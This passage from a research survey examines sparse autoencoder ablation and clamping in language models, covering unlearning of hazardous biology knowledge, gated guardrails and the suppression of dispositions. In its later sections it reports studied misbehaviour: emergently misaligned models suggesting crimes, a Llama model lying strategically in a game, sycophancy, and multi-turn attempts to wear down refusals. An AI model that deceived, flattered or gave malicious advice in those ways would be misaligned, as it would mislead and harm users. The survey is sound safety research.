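| Trigger words and labels | 76.5% (25; 93.4%) | 18.4% (9; 93.6%) | 19.9% (14; 94.7%) |
| Invented rules | 71.3% (78; 94.4%) | 47.1% (22; 95.7%) | 17.9% (20; 92.1%) |
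| Word translation | 89.9% (27; 98.7%) | 72.9% (14; 98.2%) | 66.0% (16; 97.5%) |

Accuracy fell in all 12 cases, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and always by more than in the control. This did not require negative values. The controls make this strong evidence that the selected sets contribute to the tasks, though not that every feature in a set does.

Zeroing a single feature can lower performance, but few features have this effect. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start a translation in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B. In each model, they found 22 that were active across four combinations of languages and that shifted the model's activity in a consistent direction when ablated. They then zeroed or doubled each one at the last token of the prompt and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of quality. In each model,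 only one feature clearly improved translations when doubled and worsened them when zeroed. Zeroing the one in Gemma 2 lowered quality in all 23 language settings, but the model could still translate. From English into Chinese, for example, its score fell from 63.3 to 57.5.

Zeroing a different feature, at layer 12 of Gemma 3, caused the largest drop. It lowered scores by 10 to 20 points in the four original settings, far more than zeroing the translation feature did. But doubling it also lowered scores in all four. Performance can depend on a feature staying at its normal strength even if that feature doesn't represent translation, so a large drop under zero ablation doesn't establish what a feature is for.

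In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) chose the two features for each language whose average activation was highest in that language relative to other languages. In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing just a language's two features raised the loss on text in that language much more than on text in other languages.

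This edit removed more than zero ablation does. For a unit direction d, Deng and colleagues computed

x′ = x − (d · x) d

which eliminates everything in the residual stream that points along d, including what zero ablation leaves behind when the SAE underestimates a feature's activation. It also removes whatever other features with overlapping directions contribute, and it acts even at tokens where the SAE feature is silent. The result therefore supports removing a direction completely, and is weaker evidence for setting an SAE activation to zero.

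### An aircraft classifier that ignores single features

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found almost no effect from zeroing single features in an image classifier that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last stage before classification describes each photograph with 49 vectors, one per cell of a 7 × 7 grid. Sharma selected eight features that matched recognisable details, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and tested each on the 50 image locations that activated it most strongly.

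Zeroing a feature at its strongest location lowered the logit of the correct family by 0.007 on average. Zeroing it at all 49 locations lowered the logit by 0.098. Neither edit changed any predictions. Blurring the 3 × 3 block of the photograph around the strongest location lowered the logit by 4.5 and changed 22% of predictions, while blurring a randomly placed block changed 4.5%. The features therefore identified parts of the image that affected the model's predictions, even though zeroing the features did not change those predictions.

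Sharma's likely explanation is that the classifier combines evidence from many features and locations. Two details support this. The SAE accounted for 99.8% of the variance in the activations, so the reconstruction error is very unlikely to have contained the missing evidence. And only an averaging step and the classifier itself follow the edited layer, so later processing had little opportunity to make up for the loss. But Sharma did not zero groups of features, which would have tested the explanation directly. The comparison with blurring is also uneven, because a 3 × 3 block covers 18% of the grid and carries many features.

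### Why the results differ

Redundancy explains much of the pattern. If several features carry the same information, zeroing one leaves the others in place. Deng and colleagues found signs of this in language models too. In some layers, removing two French features together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. Facts may be spread across especially many features. Hoang and colleagues used an automated search to find the smallest set of features sufficient for identifying which country a city is in. It returned between 2,828 and 12,900 features, depending on the SAE, compared with between 4 and 78 for the in-context tasks. The two searches used different criteria, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

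Later components can also reduce the effect of setting a feature to zero. When researchers remove one part of a model, other parts often seem to compensate. Ahmad and colleagues argue that these parts were already counteracting the removed one. Suppose a feature adds 10 to the model's preference for the right answer, and a later neuron responds to that feature by subtracting 4. Zeroing the feature also removes the subtraction, so the preference falls by only 6 and the feature looks less important than it is. In four language models judging true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues identified 81 downstream components connected to the one or two neurons that mattered most. Of these, 52 counteracted the neurons and 16 reinforced them. The proportions may not hold more generally, because the researchers had picked components whose output visibly concerned truth or falsity. They also did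 not test SAE features.

Zeroing more features does not reliably produce a bigger effect. On the invented rules, zeroing 78 features of the ReLU SAE lowered accuracy by 28.7 points, while zeroing 20 features of the Matryoshka SAE lowered it by 82.1. The effect seems to depend on whether the zeroed features cover the computation, which in turn depends on how the particular SAE has divided it up. The size of the edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and zeroed features that a statistical method had linked to the answer. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the 23rd, an edit only a quarter as large, raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this example after the fact as an illustration, but it shows that zeroing a relevant feature can strengthen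 the answer.

The role of the layer is less clear. Deng and colleagues repeated their edit at different layers, and the effect on the target language varied a great deal. In the other experiments, the layer changed along with the model, the SAE or the task, so they don't show what effect the layer had by itself.

Token position probably matters more. Hoang et al. and Nguyen et al. edited the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its next word. Information removed there can return only if later layers copy it again from earlier tokens. Feature 9163, by contrast, fires mainly on the words of option A, several lines before the model has to answer. Zeroing it leaves the rest of the question intact for the final token to draw on. Nobody has yet zeroed the same biology features at both positions to measure how much of the difference token position explains.

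Loss is also more sensitive than a multiple-choice score. It changes with small shifts in probability at every token, while the score changes only when another option overtakes the right one. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.999 to 0.6, the loss on that token rises by about 0.5, but the score stays the same. Farrell and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered correctly under every ordering of the options. This favours questions where the right answer is much more probable than the others, and an edit that only weakens such an answer will not change the score. Similarly, the model that Deng and colleagues tested could still write passable French despite the rise in loss they measured.

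Finally, the successful experiments mostly interfered with a procedure rather than a stored fact. In the copying task, the model can't get the right word from its training and must retrieve it from the prompt, and a few features active at the last token may be essential for this. Word translation needs both a procedure and stored vocabulary. With the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, zero ablation reduced accuracy on translation somewhat less than on the other three tasks. This is only weak evidence that procedures and stored facts respond differently, because the margin over the copying task is small and the ReLU results don't follow the pattern. Even where translation failed, the model may still have stored the German for "apple" but stopped following the format set by the demonstrations. Hoang and colleagues did not test the same words with a different kind of prompt.

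## How much does clamping suppress, and what else does it damage?

Clamping a set of features to negative values suppresses about as much hazardous biology knowledge as RMU, a fine-tuning method that scrambles a model's activations, but in a 2024 comparison it did more damage to answers on unrelated subjects. Later methods reduced the damage by clamping only when the input seems to concern the unwanted subject, and the most effective one leaves gemma-2-2b-it only slightly better than guessing on WMDP-Bio. It is less clear how much of the improvement depends on sparse features, because much of it comes from recognising the input, which simpler tools also do well.

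### Clamping many features at once

Farrell and colleagues ran the 2024 comparison on gemma-2-2b-it, with an SAE of about 16,000 features at layer 3. They clamped the 10, 20 or 50 top-ranked features at values from −1 to −100, and trained RMU models with a range of settings. The two methods lowered accuracy on the filtered WMDP-Bio questions to similar levels. Clamping lowered accuracy on the unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, although it appeared to raise the loss on ordinary web text less.

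The two measures of damage may disagree because a clamp has no effect at tokens where the selected features are inactive. Most web text doesn't activate them, so the average loss over 50,000 tokens hardly changes even if the clamp does serious harm at a few tokens. Harm at just one of those tokens can make the model get an MMLU question wrong. When Muhamed and colleagues later repeated the method with five features clamped at −200, the model got worse only on questions about human aging, the subject closest to biology. It answered 96.47% of those correctly, and 100% of the questions on history, geography and computer science.

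Clamping more features did not solve the problem. Clamping 20 or 50 features raised the loss on web text more than clamping 10, and the number of features clamped made no clear difference on MMLU. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAE training or the intervention method would have to change a great deal. Most progress since then has come from changing the intervention.

### One feature to detect, another to clamp

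Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, worked with gemma-2-2b, the base version of the same model, and an SAE at layer 7. They used harmless biology texts as the retain set instead of Wikipedia, so their selection favours features that distinguish hazardous biology from the ordinary kind. They then tested two ways of clamping:

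- Clamp Prime works like the earlier method, but it acts only when a feature's activation exceeds a small positive threshold. The best version clamped five features at −300.
- Refusal Clamp watches ten biology features. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different feature, one whose label concerns refusal, at −500.

To compare methods, they combined forgetting and side effects into one score. For each test they calculated how much of the model's accuracy above chance survived the edit:

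R = (accuracy after − 0.25) / (accuracy before − 0.25), capped at 1

score = R on MMLU × (1 − R on WMDP-Bio)

RMU lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 58.60% to 31.50%, so R is 6.5/33.6, or 0.19. It did not lower MMLU accuracy, so its score is 1 × 0.81 = 0.81. Refusal Clamp lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy further, to 27.18%, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from 57.10% to 53.52%, a loss of about 26 of the 725 questions. Its score was 0.82. The two scores are nearly equal, and a developer who cared more about preserving general knowledge than about lowering WMDP-Bio accuracy by another four points or so would choose RMU.

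The comparison also slightly favours clamping. Khoriaty and colleagues trained their RMU models with Wikipedia text as the retain set, so the training did less to preserve knowledge of ordinary biology. They acknowledge that this probably inflates their method's results on subjects such as human aging.

Refusal Clamp uses biology features only to detect the subject, then suppresses a refusal feature that has nothing to do with biology. Suppressing a refusal feature should, if anything, make a model less inclined to refuse, yet the edit still brings accuracy close to chance. This suggests that a large enough push in many other directions might have the same effect. Khoriaty and colleagues did not test this by clamping a random feature instead. Farrell and colleagues ran a similar control, described earlier, and got opposite results in two models.

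### How Dynamic SAE Guardrails decides when to clamp

Refusal Clamp reacts to a single token, so one passing mention of a virus can trigger it. Dynamic SAE Guardrails, the method of Muhamed and colleagues, judges the input as a whole:

1. Choose 20 features, using the scores based on squared activation.
2. For a text x, calculate ρ(x), the share of its tokens on which at least one of the 20 features fires.
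3. Calculate ρ for every text in the retain set, and set a threshold τ at the 95th percentile, so that only 5% of those texts exceed it.
4. For each new input, calculate ρ. If it is above τ, set all 20 features to −c at every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.12. If the chosen features fire on 24 tokens of an 80-token virology question, ρ = 24/80 = 0.30, so the method clamps them. If they fire on only 4 tokens of an 80-token history question that mentions smallpox, ρ = 0.05, so the method leaves them alone. Static clamping doesn't check ρ, so it would clamp the features on those 4 tokens.

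When the method intervenes, it makes a large change to the model's activations. It clamps the features even at tokens where they were inactive, and the best setting for biology was c = 500. If the 20 feature directions are roughly at right angles, this moves the residual stream by at least 500 × √20, or about 2,200 units, at every token. By comparison, the activation of the evolution and natural selection feature discussed earlier, in a related model, never exceeded 11.

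Muhamed and colleagues use a share of tokens instead of a count because inputs differ in length. A long encyclopedia passage can contain more biology-related tokens than a short exam question about viruses. They compared the two measures using total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. With shares, the distance from Wikipedia passages was 0.38 for MMLU questions and 0.90 for WMDP-Bio questions. With counts, the distances were 0.88 and 0.41, so the harmless MMLU questions looked less like Wikipedia than the hazardous WMDP-Bio questions did.

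### Results on hazardous knowledge

Muhamed and colleagues compared their method, Guardrails, with static clamping, RMU and four other fine-tuning methods on gemma-2-2b-it. For each method they tried many settings and reported the one with the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among those that kept at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. Guardrails did best, and more thorough tuning does not explain the result, since the listed values allow 48 combinations for Guardrails, 150 for static clamping and 280 for RMU.

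The table compares these results with those of Khoriaty and colleagues. The two groups used different versions of the model and different questions, so the fourth column shows R, calculated with the same formula, for both.

| Method | Model and questions | WMDP-Bio accuracy | Above-chance accuracy left | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | gemma-2-2b, all | 58.60% → 31.50% | 19% | 57.10% → 58.34% |
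| Clamp Prime | gemma-2-2b, all | 58.60% → 29.85% | 14% | 57.10% → 55.17% |
| Refusal Clamp | gemma-2-2b, all | 58.60% → 27.18% | 6% | 57.10% → 53.52% |
| Static clamping | gemma-2-2b-it, filtered | 100% → 59.22% | 46% | 100% → 99.03% |
| RMU | gemma-2-2b-it, filtered | 100% → 50.00% | 33% | 100% → 99.47% |
| Guardrails | gemma-2-2b-it, filtered | 100% → 29.64% | 6% | 100% → 99.34% |

The unedited model scores 100% on the filtered questions by construction, and guessing would give 25%, so a model that scores 29.64% shows little knowledge. The gap between methods was wider on cybersecurity questions, where Guardrails lowered accuracy to 26.74%, static clamping to 52.73% and RMU only to 88.00%. Muhamed and colleagues attribute RMU's poor result to the small cybersecurity forget set. Guardrails needs little data, and it kept accuracy on biology questions below 40% with as little as a fifth of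 the original texts.

The figures for side effects are less informative than they look. The 99% rule guarantees that every method in the second group scores almost the same on MMLU. With 305 questions, the difference between Guardrails and static clamping is about one question. The MMLU questions also went through the same filter, so an edit that only weakened the right answers would not show up in the score.

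The choice of subjects matters more. For the biology test, Muhamed and colleagues used the same four MMLU subjects as Farrell and colleagues, none of them biology. For the cybersecurity test, they replaced computer science with biology. Each test therefore left out the harmless subject closest to the one they were suppressing. On the biology test, all the loss under Guardrails was again in human aging, where accuracy fell to 97.62%. Questions on college biology or medicine would probably show more damage, but these results don't show how much.

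Muhamed and colleagues also used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades a model's conversation. The model scored 7.78 with Guardrails and 7.36 unedited, with a spread of 0.16 across repeated runs. These scores give no sign of general damage. The increase is hard to interpret as a benefit, though, because a method that leaves ordinary conversation alone has no obvious way of improving it.

### News articles and Harry Potter

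WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of a whole field. A publisher or a private person is more likely to want a model to forget particular texts. MUSE, an unlearning benchmark, tests this with BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It is also a harder test of precision, because the news articles to forget and to retain come from the same source, and the retain set for the books is a fan encyclopedia about Harry Potter.

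Muhamed and colleagues first fine-tuned gemma-2-2b-it on each collection to make sure it had learned the texts. MUSE then measures how well the model recalls the forget set verbatim, how well it answers questions about the forget set, and how well it answers questions about the retain set. The table includes gradient ascent, which trains the model to assign lower probability to the forget set.

| Texts and method | Verbatim recall | Knowledge of forget set | Knowledge of retain set |
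|---|---|---|---|
| News, before unlearning | 21.15 | 29.51 | 26.78 |
| News, Guardrails | 11.80 | 0.44 | 25.65 |
| News, RMU | 9.60 | 26.63 | 26.41 |
| News, gradient ascent | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Books, before unlearning | 15.80 | 33.90 | 35.28 |
| Books, Guardrails | 8.73 | 1.79 | 37.10 |
| Books, RMU | 14.89 | 32.59 | 37.13 |
| Books, gradient ascent | 2.61 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

Guardrails almost eliminated correct answers about the texts the model was meant to forget and preserved nearly all of its other knowledge. None of the fine-tuning methods did both. Gradient ascent removed more of the targeted knowledge, but it also destroyed the rest of what the model knew.

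The method was weakest on verbatim recall, which a copyright holder would care about most. Recall fell by only 44.2% for news and 44.7% for books, and RMU did better on news. Muhamed and colleagues had already lowered the news threshold to the 90th percentile to catch more of this recall, and they don't explain what remained. A clamp at −500 should make it very hard to continue a passage word for word, so the method may have failed to recognise some passages and left them unclamped. Some of the remaining score may also come from phrases that any continuation would share with the original.

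MUSE also tests whether an outsider can tell that a text was in the training data. A score between −5% and 5% counts as success, and large negative values mean the training data is easy to identify. Guardrails moved the score from −88.16% to 12.08% for news and from −98.80% to −23.18% for books. Both scores improved greatly but are still outside the target range.

### How much comes from deciding when to intervene

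Muhamed and colleagues also clamped their selected features without the gate (the test that decides whether to clamp), to separate its effect from that of the choice of features. Clamps stronger than −100 still suppressed the biology answers, but MMLU accuracy fell. With the gate, MMLU accuracy stayed above 99% and WMDP-Bio accuracy was as low or lower. The better choice of features accounted for only the 8% mentioned earlier, much less than the 30-point gap between Guardrails and static clamping in the main results.

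The gate seems to help mostly by allowing stronger clamps within the 99% rule. The best static setting under that rule used five features at −200, while Guardrails could use 20 features at −500 because it rarely clamped harmless inputs. With the gate in place, clamp strength hardly mattered. A clamp at −25 achieved most of the suppression, and results were stable from −100 to −500. The gate's threshold mattered more. Setting it above the 95th percentile let through more of the hazardous questions, and setting it below the 90th increased side effects.

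Muhamed and colleagues prove that comparing ρ with a threshold is the best possible test for a given false-alarm rate, but only under a strong assumption. For any text, the ratio of its probability among forget texts to its probability among retain texts must depend on ρ alone and never fall as ρ rises. This implies that two texts with the same ρ are equally likely to be forget texts. But a question about how vaccines work and one about making a virus more transmissible could easily have the same ρ, and a classifier that used more of the text could tell them apart.

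False alarms also matter more in real use than in the benchmark. The threshold is set so that 5% of retain texts exceed it. If the same rate applied to users' requests, and one request in a thousand concerned bioweapons, the method would clamp about 50 harmless requests for every hazardous one. The real false-alarm rate depends on what users ask and could be much lower or higher.

### Would a classifier with a refusal do as well?

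If most of the benefit comes from recognising the input, a developer could train an ordinary classifier to flag such inputs and have the system refuse them. *SoK*, the survey of unlearning methods, lists several related options under suppression, including fine-tuning a model to answer "I don't know". Neither Muhamed and colleagues nor Khoriaty and colleagues compared their method with using a classifier to trigger refusals.

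WMDP-Bio scores alone could not show which method works better. If refusals counted as wrong answers, a classifier that blocked every question would score 0%, far lower than any clamp, without changing what the model knows. A fair comparison would set the methods to stop the same number of hazardous requests, then count how many harmless requests each one disrupts.

The closest evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared ways of detecting 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Each supervised method had 144 training examples per concept. The test included difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense. *AxBench* measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is chance.

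| Detection method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Classifier based on word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |

An SAE feature detected its concept poorly when the researchers relied on the feature's description, but well when they chose the feature with labelled examples. Guardrails also chooses its features with example texts, so the second result is probably the better guide. But a classifier that only counts words did about as well, and a linear probe did slightly better. The methods ranked in much the same order when only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, which is closer to real use.

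These numbers don't show that a probe would beat Guardrails, because the SAE methods in AxBench used one feature per concept, while Guardrails pools 20. Wu and colleagues also note that a language model wrote the texts, which gives them statistical quirks that help the word counter. Still, nothing in these results suggests that detection requires an SAE.

Refusing has another advantage when the detector is wrong, because users can see that the system has blocked their request and can rephrase it or complain. A clamped model may give a wrong answer with full confidence, as gemma-2b-it did on the question about bats. However, clamping works inside the model and needs no second model to read each request. It lengthened processing time by 3.6–7.3% for inputs of 256 to 1,024 tokens, and nearly all of the added time was spent running the SAE. A linear probe on the same layer would take even less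 computation, because it needs only one weighted sum per token.

### Sparse features against simpler ways of steering

AxBench also compared methods of changing what a model writes. Wu and colleagues gave the models ordinary instructions and tried to make each answer include a chosen concept. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, following the instruction, and fluency, and the overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, and a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

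Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. Three forms of fine-tuning scored between 0.615 and 0.741. Adding the difference between average activations scored 0.239, and adding an SAE feature's direction scored 0.165. Using labelled examples to choose the feature made it much better at detecting the concept but no better at steering (0.157). With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions.

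These experiments add concepts, and the ranking might differ for suppressing them. A prompt can easily make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but an instruction to withhold dangerous knowledge has to hold up against users who want that knowledge. Wu and colleagues also attribute part of the SAEs' poor result to automatic descriptions, which tend to capture individual words instead of broader ideas. In support of this, Arad and colleagues found that steering works much better with features chosen by their effect on the output. A later reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. It also tests adding concepts, which it takes from Stack Exchange forums, and uses AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma-2-9b-it.

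### Do better SAEs suppress more?

Farrell and colleagues hoped that better SAEs would improve unlearning. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made this testable by training more than 200 SAEs of seven types and measuring each in eight ways. Their unlearning test uses Farrell and colleagues' procedure for choosing and clamping features. An SAE scores well if clamping its features lowers WMDP-Bio accuracy a lot and hardly changes MMLU accuracy.

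The original ReLU design did worse than newer types on five of the eight measures but performed comparably on unlearning. This could mean that the newer designs don't improve suppression, or that the test is too crude to detect an improvement. Karvonen and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B had enough knowledge for a meaningful measurement on only one of the existing unlearning test sets, which is a reason to suspect the test. A later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), left out the unlearning measure because it requires chat models, so the measure's reliability remains largely unexamined.

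Published scores also need careful reading because papers report them differently. *AbsTopK* (2025) takes the strongest forgetting that keeps MMLU accuracy above 0.99, then subtracts the original score from 1. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists unlearning scores between 0.002 and 0.034 for ReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. If these were remaining accuracies, the models would be scoring far below chance, so they more likely mean that almost nothing was forgotten. The SAEs were unusually dense, with roughly 900 to 1,400 of about 64,000 features active per token, so the average feature fired on 1.4% to 2.2% of tokens. A filter that discards features firing on more than 1% of retain-set tokens would have left few useful candidates.

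Even a good unlearning score would not show that an SAE has isolated a concept because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, strongly steering a few important features can change behaviour when the concept is spread over many others. They therefore designed two further tests that set features to zero. In one, a classifier has learned to judge people's professions partly from their gender, and they try to remove gender's influence by zeroing a few features. For most types of SAE, this worked less well as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, even when they zeroed more features. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, generally improved with size. If suppressing knowledge follows the same pattern, widening an ordinary SAE could make a concept harder to switch off completely, because more of it would lie in features that nobody selected.

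## Does suppression work on dispositions such as refusal, bias or misaligned personas?

Researchers have had more success switching off some dispositions than switching off knowledge. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as refusing risky requests or flattering the user. In some badly trained models, suppressing a single sparse feature has cut the rate of malicious answers to about 1%. Results on sycophancy and deception are much weaker, and most studies measured behaviour on only a narrow set of prompts.

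### Why a disposition might be easier to switch off

A disposition may depend on fewer directions in the residual stream than a body of knowledge does. A model stores many separate facts about viruses, and different questions may draw on different features. Refusal has to cover requests about burglary, malware and poisons, so the model may rely on one signal that all these requests share. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) cites earlier research in which refusal in chat models depended on a single direction, and infers that some safety training leaves a single bottleneck.

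The aim is also less demanding than removing hazardous knowledge, where a developer has to worry about what the weights still store. A model that has stopped flattering users can keep the ability to write flattery, which a novelist may need. Suppression is therefore enough, as long as it holds wherever the behaviour could appear. That is harder to test than a field of knowledge, which an exam can sample fairly well, because nobody can list all the situations in which a model might flatter or deceive.

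### Misaligned personas

The best evidence for suppression comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful examples starts to behave badly in general. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For example, they trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, and the model then suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

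To find the features responsible, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features at GPT-4o's middle layer. They ran the model before and after the harmful training on 44 prompts that tend to bring out bad behaviour, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the model with each feature by adding a multiple of its direction at every token:

x′ = x + αd

A positive α pushes the model towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. Unlike clamping, steering moves the residual stream by the same amount whether or not the feature is active. With a direction of length one, α = −6 cancels a feature whose activation is 6, but acts like an activation of −6 when the feature is inactive. Wang and colleagues adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

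Ten features each made the original GPT-4o misaligned when turned up, and reduced misalignment in the badly trained models when turned down. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which fires on speech by morally questionable characters. Several others concern sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits. This would explain why one feature can control so much behaviour.

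In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Training on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. Steering against one Gemma 2 feature, which the researchers labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations", lowered the rate to about 1% for all three kinds of training. Turning up features for safety-related behaviour, which the harmful training had weakened, worked about as well.

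But the features that most effectively made Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 misaligned did not reliably reverse misalignment across the three kinds of training. A model can evidently become misaligned in more than one way, and a feature that can cause misalignment isn't necessarily what causes it in a given model. Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 randomly chosen features per model, which almost never produced coherent misaligned answers. This control tested only whether random features cause misalignment, so it doesn't rule out that a strong push in some other direction would also suppress it.

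Removing the persona's direction, without steering the model the opposite way, has a smaller effect. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, calculated a direction from the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned and aligned answers, without using an SAE. Removing that direction lowered misalignment in a Qwen2.5 model from 21% to 10%. (Steering away from the persona during training instead raised the rate in one experiment from about 24% to 50%.) The comparison with Vetter and colleagues is loose because the models and directions differ, but the difference in effect resembles the gap between zero ablation and negative clamping on biology questions. About half the misaligned behaviour did not depend on the direction, and strong enough steering against the persona may suppress that half as well.

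A single direction for a persona may not correspond to a single feature, either. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared directions for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas with the features of a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE trained on two models at once. The closest match was for the sycophantic persona, with a cosine similarity of 0.38. Removing that feature's direction would take away only 0.38², or 14%, of the persona direction's squared length. The direction for the evil persona combined several features, including ones for violence, manipulation and adversarial prompting.

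A small amount of ordinary training also reverses emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code. Ordinary training is therefore a simple alternative to feature steering, at least when a developer has good examples from the right domain.

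### Sycophancy and deception

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested whether the directions that can cause sycophancy are also necessary for it. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 social situations and used system prompts to make it agreeable out of warmth, out of a wish for approval, or to avoid conflict. For each style, they calculated the directions in which the model's activations differed most from those under a neutral prompt. These were statistical directions, not SAE features.

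Adding eight such directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. To test necessity, Jain and colleagues removed the directions from sycophantic runs at the last token and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved, using KL divergence:

necessity = (KL after removal − KL for random directions) / (KL for zeroing the layer − KL for random directions)

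A necessity score of 0 means removal did no more than removing random directions, and 1 means it did as much as wiping out the whole layer. At layer 22 the scores were 0.063 for warmth, 0.008 for approval-seeking and 0.012 for conflict avoidance. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly. The system prompt may also have helped the model recover, since later layers could read the instruction again from earlier tokens. Wiping out a layer is also so destructive that removal could visibly change an answer and still score low. Even so, approval-seeking was the easiest style to switch on and had the lowest necessity score, which gives little support to the idea that a disposition with a compact representation is easy to switch off.

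Steering SAE features against sycophancy has had some effect. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) tests this on 50 scenarios and presents the result as evidence that the chosen features influence sycophancy. It does not claim that steering works better than an instruction in the prompt.

Deception has been harder to suppress with features chosen by label. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play a game in which it could gain by lying about its faction. The researchers turned down every feature they found with an automatic label about deception, as far as their SAE dashboard allowed, but the model still lied. Even a feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" made no difference in either direction. The labels may have been wrong, or the SAE may not have captured whatever produces strategic lies. The features may also fire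 on text about deception without playing a part when the model deceives someone.

Lying can nevertheless depend on a small part of a model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) switched off attention heads, which move information between tokens, in a model answering questions on which it lied more than 90% of the time but rarely made honest mistakes. Switching off 12 of its 1,024 heads reduced lying to the rate of its honest mistakes. The lying was simpler than in the game, but the result suggests that editing labelled features failed at least partly because of how the researchers had chosen what to edit.

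### The cost of turning refusal up

A developer can also suppress an unwanted tendency by strengthening a competing one. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini to a high positive value so that the model would comply with fewer harmful requests. They used an SAE of 24,576 features at the model's sixth layer and applied the clamp to every input. The table compares the clamp with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

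| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 58.33% | 6.03% | 68.80% | 82.50% |
| System prompt | 69.50% | 18.10% | 68.00% | 83.50% |
| Clamp at 10 | 90.65% | 40.63% | 58.62% | 69.98% |
| Clamp at 12 | 96.02% | 68.36% | 35.98% | 35.56% |

The clamp raised refusals of harmless requests more than refusals of harmful ones. With the clamp set to 12, the model refused about 38 more of every hundred harmful requests and 62 more of every hundred harmless ones. That setting also lowered the average success rate of attempts to wear down the model's refusals over several turns, from 55.92% to 32.58%. The system prompt lowered it slightly further, to 29.36%.

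The loss of general ability is more surprising, because the model never refused a question on MMLU, GSM8K or TruthfulQA but answered more of them wrongly. On MMLU it also became strongly biased towards option C. O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, to test whether refusal was unusually entangled with other abilities. This could lower accuracy even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from forcing a feature to be active everywhere, whatever concept it represents. A similar clamp in Llama 3.1 8B raised refusals of harmful requests from 59.81% to 79.97% and lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.95% to 59.09%.

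O'Brien and colleagues proposed steering only when an input calls for it. Muhamed and colleagues' Guardrails method later did this for biology and kept accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions above 99%, which supports the proposal. But conditional steering is less obviously useful for refusal, because the classifier that decides when to steer could trigger the refusal itself. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only on borderline requests, where the classifier is uncertain.

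### Social bias

Feature steering can change how biased a model's answers are, but often not in the way a feature's label suggests. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political views, adding each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. The model's general knowledge, measured by MMLU, stayed roughly intact for all 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range.

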